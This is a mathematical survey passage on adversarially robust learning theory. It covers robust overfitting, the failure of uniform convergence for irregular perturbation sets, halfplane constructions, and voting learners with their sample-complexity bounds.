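Benign overfitting concerns natural error. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser and colleagues (2021) proved for both linear regression and linear classification that a regularized model that does not quite fit the training data can have lower robust error than one that does, even when the labels are clean.

The formula of Javanmard and colleagues shows why. Suppose the labels contain no noise, ‖θ₀‖₂ = 1 and n = d/2. The interpolator with the smallest norm recovers the part of θ₀ in the span of the training inputs, which accounts for half of θ₀'s squared length. Shrinking this interpolator slightly barely affects the natural error, which is at its minimum there, but lowers both attack terms in proportion to the change. Some shrinking therefore helps however small ε is. For ε = 0.5 the errors are as follows.

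| Predictor | Natural error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict zero | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Smallest-norm interpolator | 0.50 | 1.02 |
| The same, multiplied by 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

Under attack, the exact fit does worse than a model that ignores the inputs. The best factor is 0.52, the same as in the noisy example above, because the half of θ₀ that the data do not determine acts like noise.

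Adversarial training can still fit the training data exactly. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) connects it to smallest-norm interpolators and to methods that shrink the weights. The value of ε determines which of the two we get. If we relax an exact fit so that the training errors have average size t, these errors raise the robust training loss by about 2ε‖θ‖t. The norm can then fall by at most ct for some constant c, which lowers the loss by about 2ε²‖θ‖ct. When ε is below 1/c, the increase is larger than the reduction, so robust training keeps the exact fit.

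These results are about particular interpolators, and a different one might be more robust. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) raises this objection to earlier work. When labels are noisy, every interpolator has to reproduce them exactly, so an adversary who can move a new input onto a training input causes an error as large as the noise in that input's label. In high dimension, though, training inputs are usually too far away for a small attack to reach.

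### The norm that the optimizer chooses

Even without an explicit penalty, a learner favours solutions that are small in some norm. Tsilivis and colleagues, whose comparison of coordinate descent and gradient descent appeared in the section on MNIST, identify the architecture as a second source of this implicit bias. For example, suppose we write each weight as a product, wⱼ = aⱼbⱼ, and train a and b instead of w. The model can still represent the same linear classifiers, but the smallest possible value of aⱼ² + bⱼ² for a given wⱼ is 2|wⱼ|, so a preference for a small ℓ2 norm of the factors becomes a preference for a small ℓ1 norm of w.

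The choice of norm describes the limit of training, but training can take a very long time to get close to that limit. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) analyses an example with two positive inputs, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), and an ℓ∞ attack of radius 1/4. The robust classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin has direction (1, 0), and gradient descent converges to it for every fixed step size. After t steps, the distance between the current direction and the limit is about log log t / log t, which is 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. A bound for the limiting classifier may therefore not apply to the classifier we have when we stop training.

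### When more data widens the gap

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, studied how additional training data affect robustly trained models' performance on unperturbed test data. For two Gaussian classes and a linear loss, they found three regimes, which depend on the adversary's strength. More data always help when the adversary is weak, but when it is strong they hurt, except perhaps at the very beginning. With an adversary of intermediate strength, the test loss can fall, rise and fall again as data are added.

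A model with two features can reproduce this. The features have means 1.05y and 0.7y and noise of standard deviation 2, each weight lies between −1 and 1, and the loss is minus the score. For an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 1, robust training averages yx for each feature and uses the feature only if this average exceeds 1 in absolute value. Ordinary training always uses both features, and the averages determine only the signs of their weights. The table gives expected scores on new inputs, so higher is better.

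| Examples | Ordinary training, no attack | Robust training, no attack | Difference | Robust training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.07 | −0.76 |
| 9 | 1.42 | 0.78 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 144 | 1.75 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.02 |
| 1,600 | 1.75 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.04 |

With few examples, the weaker feature's sample mean often exceeds the threshold by chance, so robust training uses the feature. This raises the clean score because the feature does predict the label. By 144 examples, training usually drops the weaker feature because the adversary can overcome it, and the clean score falls. At that point, training also still rejects the stronger feature about 38% of the time, because its true mean is only just above the threshold. With more data, this error becomes rarer and the clean score rises again.

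The widening gap in the table is between robust and ordinary training, not between training and test error. Robust training is meant to improve the score under attack, and that score rises with every increase in sample size. With unlimited data it reaches 0.05, while the clean score remains 0.7 below that of ordinary training.

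## Perturbation sets for which uniform convergence fails

In every case so far, the adversary could move each input within a ball of the same norm and radius, and some finite number of examples was enough for uniform convergence. For some other combinations of classifiers and perturbation sets, no finite number is enough. Montasser and colleagues (2019) constructed a class with VC dimension 1, about as easy as a class can be in ordinary learning, for which robust ERM and every other proper learner can fail at any sample size.

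### One classifier for every pattern of errors

The construction starts with m inputs x₁, …, x_m whose perturbation sets U(xᵢ) do not overlap. For each string b of m bits, the class contains one classifier h_b, which outputs −1 at one hidden point in U(xᵢ) for each i with bᵢ = 1, and +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers share a hidden point, and none of the inputs xᵢ is a hidden point.

For m = 2, let the inputs be 0 and 10 on a line, both with label +1, and let ε = 1. The perturbation sets are then the intervals [−1, 1] and [9, 11].

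| String b | Points that h_b labels −1 | Robust error at 0 | Robust error at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | none | no | no |
| 10 | 0.5 | yes | no |
| 01 | 10.5 | no | yes |
| 11 | 0.7 and 10.7 | yes | yes |

All four patterns of robust errors occur, so the adversarial VC dimension is at least 2. The ordinary VC dimension is only 1, because no pair of points gets all four combinations of labels. The points 0.7 and 10.7 always get the same label as each other, and for any other pair, no classifier labels both points −1.

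The same reasoning works for every m. The class then has 2^m classifiers and an adversarial VC dimension of at least m, but V is still 1. Each perturbation set must contain 2^(m−1) hidden points (524,288 for m = 20), which is possible because an interval or a ball contains infinitely many points.

Without an attack, all the classifiers have the same error, because they all output +1 at every xᵢ. They differ only in their robust errors, and the learner cannot infer the robust errors of h_b on the other inputs from those on the training inputs.

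### Why no proper learner succeeds

A large adversarial VC dimension rules out fast uniform convergence, but it does not rule out learning. The class above contains the classifier that is +1 everywhere, and a learner that chooses it makes no robust errors on positive examples. Montasser and colleagues therefore remove it. They start from 3m inputs instead of m and keep only the classifiers whose strings contain exactly m ones, so each remaining classifier makes robust errors on exactly m of the 3m inputs.

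Choose 2m of the inputs at random and let the data be uniform over these, always with label +1. One classifier makes all its robust errors on the m inputs left out, so its robust risk is zero and the problem is realizable. To find this classifier, the learner would have to identify the missing inputs, but m examples contain at most m different inputs. Even if the learner avoids errors on those, its classifier must make m errors among the rest, and each unseen input belongs to the distribution with probability at least 1/2. On average, at least m/2 of the errors fall on the 2m inputs that occur, so the expected robust risk is at least 1/4.

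With m = 1, there are three inputs, two of which occur, and the learner sees one of them. It has to guess which of the other two never occurs, and a wrong guess gives a robust risk of 1/2, so the expected risk is 25%. For large m, the expected risk of the best proper learner is slightly higher, about 27%, because some of the m examples are repeats.

Since the average over these distributions is at least 1/4, the expected risk is at least 1/4 for one of them. No risk exceeds 1, so the risk must be above 1/8 with probability at least (1/4 − 1/8)/(7/8) = 1/7. These are the constants in the lemma of Montasser and colleagues: for every m there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 on which every proper learner, given m examples from some realizable distribution, has a robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. (In this construction the risk cannot exceed 1/2, so the same calculation actually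 gives a probability of at least 1/3.)

The class in the lemma depends on m, so a larger sample could still solve the problem. To prevent this, Montasser and colleagues combine the classes for all m into one. Each m gets its own group of 3m inputs, and the classifiers built for one group output −1 at every input of all the other groups. A learner therefore gains nothing by choosing a classifier from the wrong group. The combined class still has VC dimension 1, but no finite sample size is enough for a proper learner to succeed on every distribution. For any single distribution in the proof, enough data solves the problem, because the learner eventually sees all 2m inputs.

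The failure comes from requiring the learner to output a member of the class. The classifier that is +1 everywhere has zero robust risk on all of these distributions, but it is not in the class. Hanneke and Shaeiri's voting scheme avoids this restriction.

This proof uses ordinary balls as perturbation sets but unusual classifiers, which make errors only at isolated points. In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) point out that the impossibility depends on the combination of class and perturbation sets, and that it does not arise for linear classifiers under ℓp attacks. This leaves the case of ordinary linear classifiers with unusual perturbation sets.

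### Halfplanes with irregular perturbation sets

A halfplane can misclassify just one of the points the adversary can use, even though it cannot make errors only at isolated points of the plane. The construction places 2^m points c_b evenly on a circle of radius 1, one for each string b of m bits, and m inputs xᵢ near the centre, all with label +1. The perturbation set U(xᵢ) contains xᵢ and every c_b with bᵢ = 1.

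A line close to the edge of the circle can cut off a single point c_b. Let h_b be the halfplane that is negative only beyond this line. It correctly classifies all the inputs and every other point of the circle. The adversary can move xᵢ to c_b exactly when bᵢ = 1, so h_b makes robust errors on exactly those inputs. For m = 2, with x₁ = (0.1, 0) and x₂ = (−0.1, 0), the four halfplanes are:

| String b | Point c_b | h_b is negative where | Robust errors |
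|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (1, 0) | first coordinate > 0.5 | none |
| 10 | (0, 1) | second coordinate > 0.5 | x₁ |
| 01 | (−1, 0) | first coordinate < −0.5 | x₂ |
| 11 | (0, −1) | second coordinate < −0.5 | x₁ and x₂ |

The adversarial VC dimension is at least m, although halfplanes have an ordinary VC dimension of 3. If we add a separate group of inputs for each m, a single choice of perturbation sets makes the adversarial VC dimension infinite.

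Robust ERM can then return a classifier with high robust risk. Suppose m = 20 and the data are uniform over the 20 inputs. A training set of ten examples contains about eight different inputs on average. The halfplane whose string has zeros for these inputs and ones for the others makes no robust errors on the training set, but its robust risk is about 60%, even though its natural risk is zero. A halfplane that is positive on the whole disc has zero robust risk. Robust ERM may return either halfplane, because neither makes robust errors on the training set.

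A more careful proper learner succeeds here, and its success does not depend on all the labels being positive. Suppose that some halfspace in d dimensions is robustly correct on all the data and that every perturbation set is closed and bounded. The learner picks the halfspace whose boundary is as far as possible from all perturbed versions of the training inputs, or a constant classifier if all the training labels agree. Finding this halfspace is a convex optimization problem with d + 1 unknowns and one convex constraint per training example. In such a problem, the number of constraints whose removal changes the solution is at most the number of unknowns, a fact that *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) uses for problems in power systems. The leave-one-out argument for classes separated by a margin therefore gives the same bound as before, (d + 1)/(n + 1),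 whatever the shapes of the perturbation sets. In the plane, 299 examples are enough for an expected robust risk of at most 1%, although uniform convergence over all halfplanes may not hold at any sample size. The argument needs the realizable setting because otherwise the convex problem has no solution.

Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that irregular perturbation sets can cause problems for linear classifiers, and their result covers every proper learner. Their setting differs in that they exclude halfspaces whose boundary is more than a distance W from the origin. Every remaining boundary crosses a sphere of radius slightly larger than W, so every classifier in the class mislabels some part of it, whichever label is correct.

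The construction divides the sphere into regions, one for each way of choosing m of 3m inputs, which gives about 30 million regions for m = 10. The perturbation set U(xᵢ) contains every region whose choice includes xᵢ. A classifier that mislabels a point in a region therefore makes robust errors on all m inputs chosen for that region. For each region, some classifier makes errors only there. The rest of the proof is the counting argument of Montasser and colleagues, with the same constants of 1/8 and 1/7.

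Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare the limit W to regularization, but the comparison is doubtful. The usual penalty shrinks the weight vector and leaves the offset free, which tends to push the boundary away from the origin rather than keep it close. The maximum-margin learner above minimizes exactly this penalty and must be able to choose a distant boundary.

### Which perturbation sets are safe

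Uniform convergence can fail even when every perturbation set is convex. Montasser, Goel and colleagues observed that if a halfspace classifies every point in U(x) correctly, it also classifies every weighted average of those points correctly. In the circle example, we can therefore fill in each U(xᵢ) to make a convex polygon without changing any robust error, so the adversarial VC dimension remains at least m.

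The d + 1 theorem for halfspaces requires all perturbation sets to be translates of one convex, symmetric set, so for a given w the attack lowers every score by the same amount. In the circle example, the polygons have different shapes, so the drop in score depends on the input as well as w.

Different sizes are fairly harmless. Let ε(x) be an attack radius that can vary from input to input, and write t for the offset, since b is a bit string here. A halfspace is robustly right on (x, y) when

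y(⟨w, x⟩ − t) − ε(x)‖w‖∗ > 0.

The left side is linear in d + 2 numbers: the d weights, the offset and ‖w‖∗. By a standard result, the VC dimension of a class defined this way is at most the number of such parameters, here d + 2. If the perturbation sets instead come in J different convex, symmetric shapes, each shape has its own drop in the score, and the bound becomes d + 1 + J. An adversary with a new shape for every input, as in the circle example, makes J as large as the number of inputs, so the bound becomes useless.

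Unbounded perturbations can lower the dimension for halfspaces, as can very large perturbation sets for other classes. If U(x) is the whole input space, only constant classifiers can be robustly correct, and the adversarial VC dimension is at most 1 for every class. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) proves that the dimension is 2 for linear classifiers on bit strings when the adversary can flip all but one of the bits. Montasser and colleagues give the extreme example of the class of all classifiers on an infinite space. Its ordinary VC dimension is infinite, but if U(x) is the whole space and the problem is realizable, one example is enough because it shows which constant classifier is correct.

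### At most k perturbations per input

*Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) allows perturbation sets of any shape, provided that each U(x) contains at most k points and the learner knows which ones. One of its motivating examples is a spammer who rewrites a message to get past a filter.

Uniform convergence holds in this setting for every class of finite VC dimension, and the proof is short. Together, n examples have at most kn perturbed versions. By the pattern count used earlier for halfspaces, a class of VC dimension V can label kn points in at most (ekn/V)^V ways, and these labels determine which examples have robust errors. If the class produces all 2^n patterns of robust errors on n examples, then

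2^n ≤ (ekn/V)^V.

The left side grows much faster than the right, so n is at most of order V log k (for k of at least 2). Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues give this argument with a slightly cruder count, which gives a bound of order V log(Vk). Solving the inequality numerically gives the following limits for halfplanes and for halfspaces on MNIST images.

| Perturbations per input, k | Adversarial VC dimension at most, V = 3 | At most, V = 785 |
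|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 6,050 |
| 1,000 | 46 | 12,000 |
| 1 million | 78 | 20,500 |

In 2018, Attias and colleagues gave a bound of order (V k log k + log(1/δ))/α² examples, which grows slightly faster than k. In a later version, they reduced the factor k log k to log k, apart from smaller logarithmic factors, still using uniform convergence and a single run of robust ERM. Montasser's paper on bagging reports this result and removes the remaining log k by voting.

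The dependence on log k is unavoidable for uniform convergence. In the circle example, each perturbation set has k = 2^(m−1) + 1 points, so with k = 1,025 the adversarial VC dimension of halfplanes can be 11 or more, and the counting argument limits it to 46. Montasser and colleagues note that their impossibility proof also implies a factor of log k for proper learners in some cases, whatever the VC dimension.

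For ordinary attacks on images, however, the bound is very loose. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 8/255 lets each of an image's 3,072 colour values take up to 17 whole numbers, so k can be as large as 17^3072. The counting argument then gives an upper bound of more than 12,000 times V on the adversarial VC dimension of halfspaces, which is equal to V. The bound is loose because it uses only the number of perturbations, and not that they form a box of the same shape around each image.

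### How realistic are these sets?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their own perturbation sets as "highly combinatorial" and unlikely to match any practical attack. The circle example is no more realistic. With m = 10, there are 1,024 points on the circle, and a halfplane that cuts off just one of them can reach no deeper into the circle than 0.00002 times the radius. The adversary must also be able to reach a particular half of these points from each input, and none of the others.

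Such slivers no longer matter in the relaxed setting from the section on margins, where the learner competes only with the best classifier under an attack that reaches γ further. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a variant of robust ERM there that enlarges the perturbation sets by a random amount of at most γ during training. It learns halfspaces whose boundary lies within W of the origin from on the order of d²/α² examples, up to a logarithmic factor, for any perturbation sets of bounded diameter. The proof replaces each enlarged set with a finite grid of points and then applies the argument for k perturbations. The bound has a factor of d² because the VC dimension and log k each contribute a factor of d, the latter because the number of grid points is exponential in d.

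We can also weaken the requirement by changing how we count errors. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, study losses that lie between the average error over U(x) and the worst error. For one family of these losses, proper learners can learn every class of finite VC dimension with a sample size close to that of ordinary learning, but for another natural loss of this kind, finite VC dimension is still not enough.

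The theorem for translates of one convex set does not cover some practical attacks. Montasser, Goel and colleagues mention rotations and translations of images, and Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, mentions small stickers on traffic signs that fool self-driving cars. In both cases the shape of the perturbation set depends on the image. Still, for linear classifiers we can often use a counting argument to limit how much such perturbation sets weaken uniform convergence.

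Suppose an adversary can rotate an MNIST digit by any whole number of degrees up to 30 in either direction, and shift it by up to 3 whole pixels horizontally and vertically. Each image then has 61 × 49 = 2,989 versions, so the adversarial VC dimension of halfspaces is at most about 13,400, or 17 times the ordinary VC dimension.

A sticker seems harder, because its pixels can take infinitely many values. Let it cover a square of 5 × 5 pixels anywhere in the image, with each pixel anywhere between 0 and 1. Every such sticker is a weighted average of stickers whose pixels are all 0 or 1, so a halfspace that is right on all of the black-and-white stickers in a given position is right on the grey ones too. With 576 positions, this leaves 576 × 2^25, or about 19 billion, versions of each image. The adversarial VC dimension is then at most about 32,000, which is 41 times the ordinary one. (These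 are upper limits, and the true dimensions may be much lower.)

These attacks apply the same short procedure to every image, whereas the counterexamples require a separately designed perturbation set for each input. An infinite adversarial VC dimension is therefore mostly a theoretical concern for linear classifiers on raw pixels.

The failure of uniform convergence is harder to dismiss for linear classifiers on computed features, such as the last layer of a neural network. Montasser, Goel and colleagues point out that even if U(x) is an ordinary ball, the features of its points can form a complicated, non-convex set. The shape of this set can also vary between inputs, in which case the d + 1 theorem does not apply to the last layer, even under a standard ℓ∞ attack.

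## Voting among robust classifiers

A learner can succeed by outputting a vote among several members of the class, even where every proper learner fails. Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that this works for every class of finite VC dimension V and every choice of perturbation sets, but their sample size could be exponential in V. Two papers removed the exponential dependence in 2026. Montasser's paper on bagging, from August, proves that on the order of (V + log(1/δ))/α examples suffice in the realizable case. Hanneke and Shaeiri independently obtained the same bound in September, along with a bound of (V + log(1/δ))/α² for the agnostic case. Ordinary learning already requires this many examples for the worst distribution, so no bound that covers all perturbation sets can improve on these results by more than a constant factor.

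### The boosting learner of 2019

The 2019 learner runs robust ERM on every subset of the training set of a certain size, of order V. It then searches for a vote among the resulting classifiers that is right on every perturbation of every training input. There may be infinitely many perturbations, but the number of classifiers is finite, so the learner keeps one perturbation for each pattern of right and wrong answers across the classifiers.

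Suppose we put any weights on these points. By ordinary learning theory, there is a set of order V points such that every classifier in H that is right on all of them errs on less than a third of the total weight. Each point in this set is a perturbation of some training input. Robust ERM on those training inputs returns a classifier that is right on all their perturbations, and so on the whole set. So for any weights, one of the learner's classifiers errs on less than a third of the total. Boosting, a standard method for combining classifiers, repeatedly picks such a classifier and raises the weights of the points it gets wrong. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are right at every point, so their majority vote makes no robust errors on the training set.

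Montasser and colleagues use a compression argument to show that the vote also does well on new inputs. If k of the n training examples determine a classifier that makes no robust errors on any of the n, its robust risk is, with high probability, at most of order (k log n)/n. Each voter depends on order V examples, so k is small if there are few voters. Randomly selecting order V\* voters is enough to keep the majority right at every point, where V\* is the **dual VC dimension** of H. This is the size of the largest set of classifiers in H for which every possible pattern of answers occurs at some input. The sample size is therefore of order V·V\*/α, up to logarithms.

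For halfplanes, V\* = 2. Two crossing lines divide the plane into four regions, one for each pattern of two answers, but three lines produce at most seven regions, too few for the eight patterns of three answers. The same counting argument gives V\* = d for halfspaces in d dimensions, so the 2019 bound is of order d²/α for them. In other classes, V\* can be as large as 2^(V+1) − 1. For V = 10, the product V·V\* can reach 20,470.

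### Errors at different perturbations

The 2026 proofs rely on the fact that two robust ERMs trained on different samples tend to err at different perturbations of the same input, and they need no compression. The halfplanes from the previous section are an example. In that construction, a circle has one point c_b for each string b of m bits, and the adversary can move the input xᵢ to c_b whenever bᵢ = 1. The halfplane h_b misclassifies c_b and no other point on the circle.

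Let m = 4, and suppose that the training set contains x₁, x₂ and x₃, while x₄ is new. Suppose also the worst case for robust ERM, in which it returns the halfplane whose string has zeros for the inputs it is trained on and ones for all others. Running it on each of the eight subsets of the training set gives eight different halfplanes. All eight make a robust error on x₄, since each cuts off a point to which the adversary can move x₄. But these eight points are different, so wherever the adversary moves x₄, at least seven of the halfplanes classify it correctly, and the majority vote makes no robust error.

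Every voter errs somewhere in U(x₄), which counts toward its own robust risk. The vote fails only if at least half of the voters err at the same point, and the largest share that do is 12.5%.

Montasser bounds the second number with ordinary learning theory. If the adversary had to fix one perturbation φ(x) for every input x in advance, replacing each x with φ(x) would give an ordinary learning problem of VC dimension at most V. Robust ERM is right on every perturbation of its training inputs, including φ(x), so it is an ordinary ERM for this problem and has a low error. Let φ(x) be the perturbation at which the largest share of voters err. This choice depends on the voters as a group, but it is the same for all of them, so the argument still applies. An adversary attacking a single classifier would choose φ to suit that classifier, and ordinary learning theory would then give no bound.

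In Montasser's lemma the voters are robust ERMs trained on many independent samples of size n. If a(x) is the largest share of them that err at one point of U(x), the mean of a(x)² is at most of order V/n. The vote can fail only where a(x) is at least 1/2, and by Markov's inequality the probability of this is at most four times the mean of a(x)². (Bounding the mean of a(x) itself with classical results would cost an extra factor of log(n/V).)

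A real learner has only one training set, so Montasser trains the voters on bootstrap samples, drawn at random with replacement from that set. A bootstrap sample as large as the training set leaves out any given example with probability about 37%. These samples vary enough for the lemma to still hold, with a larger constant.

### Counting the mistakes of the vote

Hanneke and Shaeiri's voters are robust ERMs trained on half-samples, which the learner draws by tossing a coin for each training example to decide whether to keep it. In the idealized version, the ERM trained on each of the 2ⁿ subsets of the training set gets one vote.

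In their proof for the realizable case, Hanneke and Shaeiri take n + 1 examples, leave out each in turn, and train the vote on the remaining n. Let q be the number of left-out examples on which the corresponding vote makes a robust error. They show that q is at most 60V, however large n is.

For each of these q examples, fix a witness zᵢ, a perturbation in U(xᵢ) that at least half of the voters trained without example i misclassify. Then draw a random half-sample of all n + 1 examples and let h be the robust ERM trained on it.

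If q is too large, two counts of h's errors at the witnesses contradict each other. If the half-sample contains example i, h is right at zᵢ. The half-sample omits example i with probability 1/2, and then h is wrong at zᵢ with probability at least 1/2. So h errs at q/4 or more witnesses on average. Since h cannot err at more than q witnesses, at least one in ten half-samples must give an h that errs at q/6 or more.

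For the other count, take any particular pattern of right and wrong answers with at least q/6 errors. The classifier h can produce this pattern only if the half-sample contains none of the examples it gets wrong, which has probability at most 2^(−q/6). Sauer's lemma, the pattern count used earlier for halfspaces, says that a class of VC dimension V produces at most (eq/V)^V patterns on q fixed points. Putting the two counts together gives

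1/10 ≤ (eq/V)^V · 2^(−q/6).

The right side shrinks exponentially as q grows, so the inequality fails for large q. For halfplanes, V = 3. If q were 180, there would be at most 972,151 patterns, each with probability at most 2^(−30). Together they would account for less than 0.1% of the half-samples, but the first count requires 10%. The vote therefore makes fewer than 180 mistakes, which is 60V. (Adding up the probabilities more carefully lowers the bound to about 24V.)

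By the same leave-one-out argument as for the maximum-margin hyperplane, the expected robust risk of the vote is at most 60V/(n + 1).

Uniform convergence in ordinary learning also follows from Sauer's lemma, and the lemma applies in this proof because the witnesses are fixed before any single classifier is considered. In the circle example, halfplanes produce all 2^m patterns of robust errors on m inputs, but at most m² − m + 2 patterns of errors at one fixed witness per input. Uniform convergence fails for the robust risk but still holds for errors at fixed perturbations, which is sufficient for the voting argument.

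A bound on the expected risk still allows the risk to be high for an occasional training set. To get a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, both papers combine votes trained on the first t examples for many values of t. Testing each vote on example t + 1 gives an unbiased estimate of its robust risk. If we shuffle the first t + 1 examples, the tested one is equally likely to be any of them, so the leave-one-out bound applies to the same test. Averages over many values of t stay close to their expectations, which limits the average robust risk of the votes to order (V + log(1/δ))/n. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, the final classifier is the majority of these votes. Wherever it errs, at least half of the votes err at the same point, so its robust risk is at most twice their average.

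### Noisy labels

In the agnostic case, robust ERM may err on its own training examples, so the first count no longer works. Let r be the smallest number of robust errors that any classifier in H makes on all n examples. For each example i, let zᵢ be the point of U(xᵢ) at which the largest share of the voters trained without example i err, and let pᵢ be that share.

On the examples in its half-sample, h makes no more robust errors than the best classifier does, which is r/2 on average. On the examples outside it, h errs at ½ Σ pᵢ witnesses on average. The difference between these two counts measures how well the errors of h at the witnesses correlate with the coin tosses that decided which examples to drop. Rademacher complexity limits this correlation, and at n fixed points it allows a difference of order √(Vn) at most. Hence

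Σ pᵢ ≤ r + C√(Vn)

for some constant C. Dividing by n shows that the average pᵢ exceeds the best error rate on the sample by at most order √(V/n), which falls below α once n is of order V/α².

A majority vote can err on every example with pᵢ ≥ 1/2, and there can be as many as 2 Σ pᵢ of these. If the best classifier has a robust risk of 10%, the guarantee for the majority vote would be close to 20%. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore predict +1 when the share of voters for +1 is at least some threshold u, which need not be 1/2. If we draw u at random between 0 and 1, the probability of a robust error on example i is exactly pᵢ, so at least one threshold makes at most Σ pᵢ robust errors. The learner finds a good threshold by testing candidates on a held-out third of the data, which is an ordinary learning problem of VC dimension 1.

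With a refinement that ignores small values of pᵢ, the excess robust risk is of order

√( R(V + log(1/δ)) / n ) + (V + log(1/δ)) / n,

where R is the lowest robust risk in H. For R = 0 this is the realizable rate. Montasser's agnostic bound comes from a general reduction to the realizable case and contains an extra factor of log² n in the term with V.

### How many classifiers have to vote

With 1,000 training examples, the idealized vote would need 2^1000 runs of robust ERM. A random selection of voters also works if their shares of right and wrong answers are close to the ideal ones at every point at once. This is again uniform convergence, with the roles of points and classifiers exchanged, so the number of voters depends on the dual VC dimension. Montasser's learner needs on the order of V\* + log(1/δ) runs. These runs are independent and can run in parallel, whereas boosting rounds must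 run in sequence.

Montasser also proved that a learner that can access the class only through robust ERM needs at least on the order of V\* runs. The smallest case of the construction has V = 1 and V\* = 3. Its classifiers are f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and its points are pairs (b, J), where b is the correct label and J is a set of at most one index. Every classifier outputs b at (b, J) except any classifier whose index is in J, which outputs the opposite label. Suppose that two runs of robust ERM have returned f₁ and f₂.

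| Point | Correct label | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = +1, J = {1} | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| b = −1, J = {2} | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The two points have different labels, but f₁ and f₂ each predict the same label for both. A learner given only these two classifiers cannot tell the points apart, and the proof shuffles the names of the points so that the training data do not help either. With a third classifier, at most one of the three is wrong at any point, so their majority vote is right everywhere.

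In the general construction, at most 2^V − 1 classifiers are wrong at each point, so a majority vote of V\* = 2^(V+1) − 1 different classifiers is always correct. For any learner that makes fewer than V\* calls, there is a class and distribution of this kind on which its robust risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has. Avoiding this takes at least 2,047 calls for V = 10 and about 2.1 million for V = 20. Bagging removes the exponential dependence on V from the number of examples, but for some classes the number of calls is still exponential in V.

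Halfspaces need far fewer runs, on the order of d + log(1/δ), because V\* is only d. For MNIST images, that is some constant times 784. The lower bound does not apply to halfspaces, and they often need no vote. A single robust ERM learns them under an ℓp attack, and the maximum-margin learner succeeds with irregular perturbation sets in the realizable case.

For halfplanes, the learner can even replace the vote with a single halfplane. Apart from points exactly on a boundary, some halfplane agrees with the majority wherever fewer than a quarter of the voters dissent. Otherwise there would be four such points whose majority labels no halfplane can reproduce. But fewer than a quarter of the voters dissent at each of the four points, so at least one voter agrees with the majority at all four, and that voter is itself a halfplane. In d dimensions, the threshold is 1/(d + 2) instead of a quarter.

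Hanneke and Shaeiri show that if a class has this property for a share of 1/k, it has a proper learner that needs on the order of (kV log k + log(1/δ))/α examples in the realizable case, for all perturbation sets. For halfspaces this is d² log d/α, compared with d/α for the maximum-margin learner. Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues ruled out proper learning for halfspaces with a limited distance from the origin, so that class cannot have the property for any finite k.

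### Constants, computation and particular distributions

The constants in these theorems are large. For an expected robust risk of 1%, the bound of 60V/(n + 1) requires 18,000 examples for halfplanes, compared with 299 for the maximum-margin learner. For halfspaces on MNIST images it requires 4.7 million, compared with 78,500. The high-probability guarantees require even more examples. The last steps of Montasser's proof alone multiply the constant by 448.

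All of the theorems also assume that robust ERM can be carried out. Montasser, Goel and colleagues gave an algorithm for halfspaces that relies on a fast separation procedure. They proved that at least an approximate version of this procedure is necessary, because without one we cannot efficiently check whether a given halfspace is robustly correct on a given example. They also cite a result on classifiers whose boundary is the zero set of a quadratic polynomial. Ordinary learning of this class is easy in the realizable case, but robust ERM under ℓ∞ attacks is intractable under the standard assumption that NP ≠ RP. For networks, adversarial training only approximates robust ERM, and Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether a vote among adversarially trained classifiers would generalize better or reduce robust overfitting.

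The sample sizes are optimal when the guarantee must cover every distribution and every perturbation set. For a fixed distribution, robust learning can still need many more examples than natural learning, as it did with the two Gaussian classes. Fixing the perturbation sets can reduce the number of examples needed, and Montasser and colleagues gave a lower bound for this case in 2019. They call a set of m inputs robustly shattered if each input xᵢ lies in the perturbation sets of two centres, one for each label, and, for every choice of labels, some classifier in H correctly labels the whole perturbation set of each chosen centre. If such a set exists, robust learning needs at least order m/α examples. They left open whether the size of the largest such set also gives an upper bound. A dimension introduced later characterizes robust learnability, but its definition involves graphs that can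 be infinite.

### Competing with a slightly stronger attack

Before 2026, the exponential bound was a reason to relax the goal. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022) compare the learner's robust risk at radius ε with the lowest robust risk in H at the larger radius (1 + γ)ε, where the tolerance γ is a fraction of the radius. They argue that we rarely know exactly how large a harmless perturbation can be, so it makes little sense to insist on the best result for one radius.

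Their first learner randomly perturbs the training inputs, runs ordinary ERM on them and smooths the result by predicting the majority label in a small neighbourhood of each new input. Practitioners had long used both perturbation and smoothing. Although the method can fail without tolerance, with it the method learns every class of finite VC dimension in the realizable case from order V(1 + 1/γ)^O(d)/α examples. This bound is exponential in d, and even if the exponent were exactly d, the factor (1 + 1/γ)^d would be 26 billion for γ = 0.1 and d = 10. Their second learner uses compression and needs only order d·V·log(1 + 1/γ)/α² examples, up to logarithmic factors, even in the agnostic case.

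*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) gives a simpler method. In the realizable case, the learner runs robust ERM once, at the larger radius, and smooths the result over balls of radius γε.

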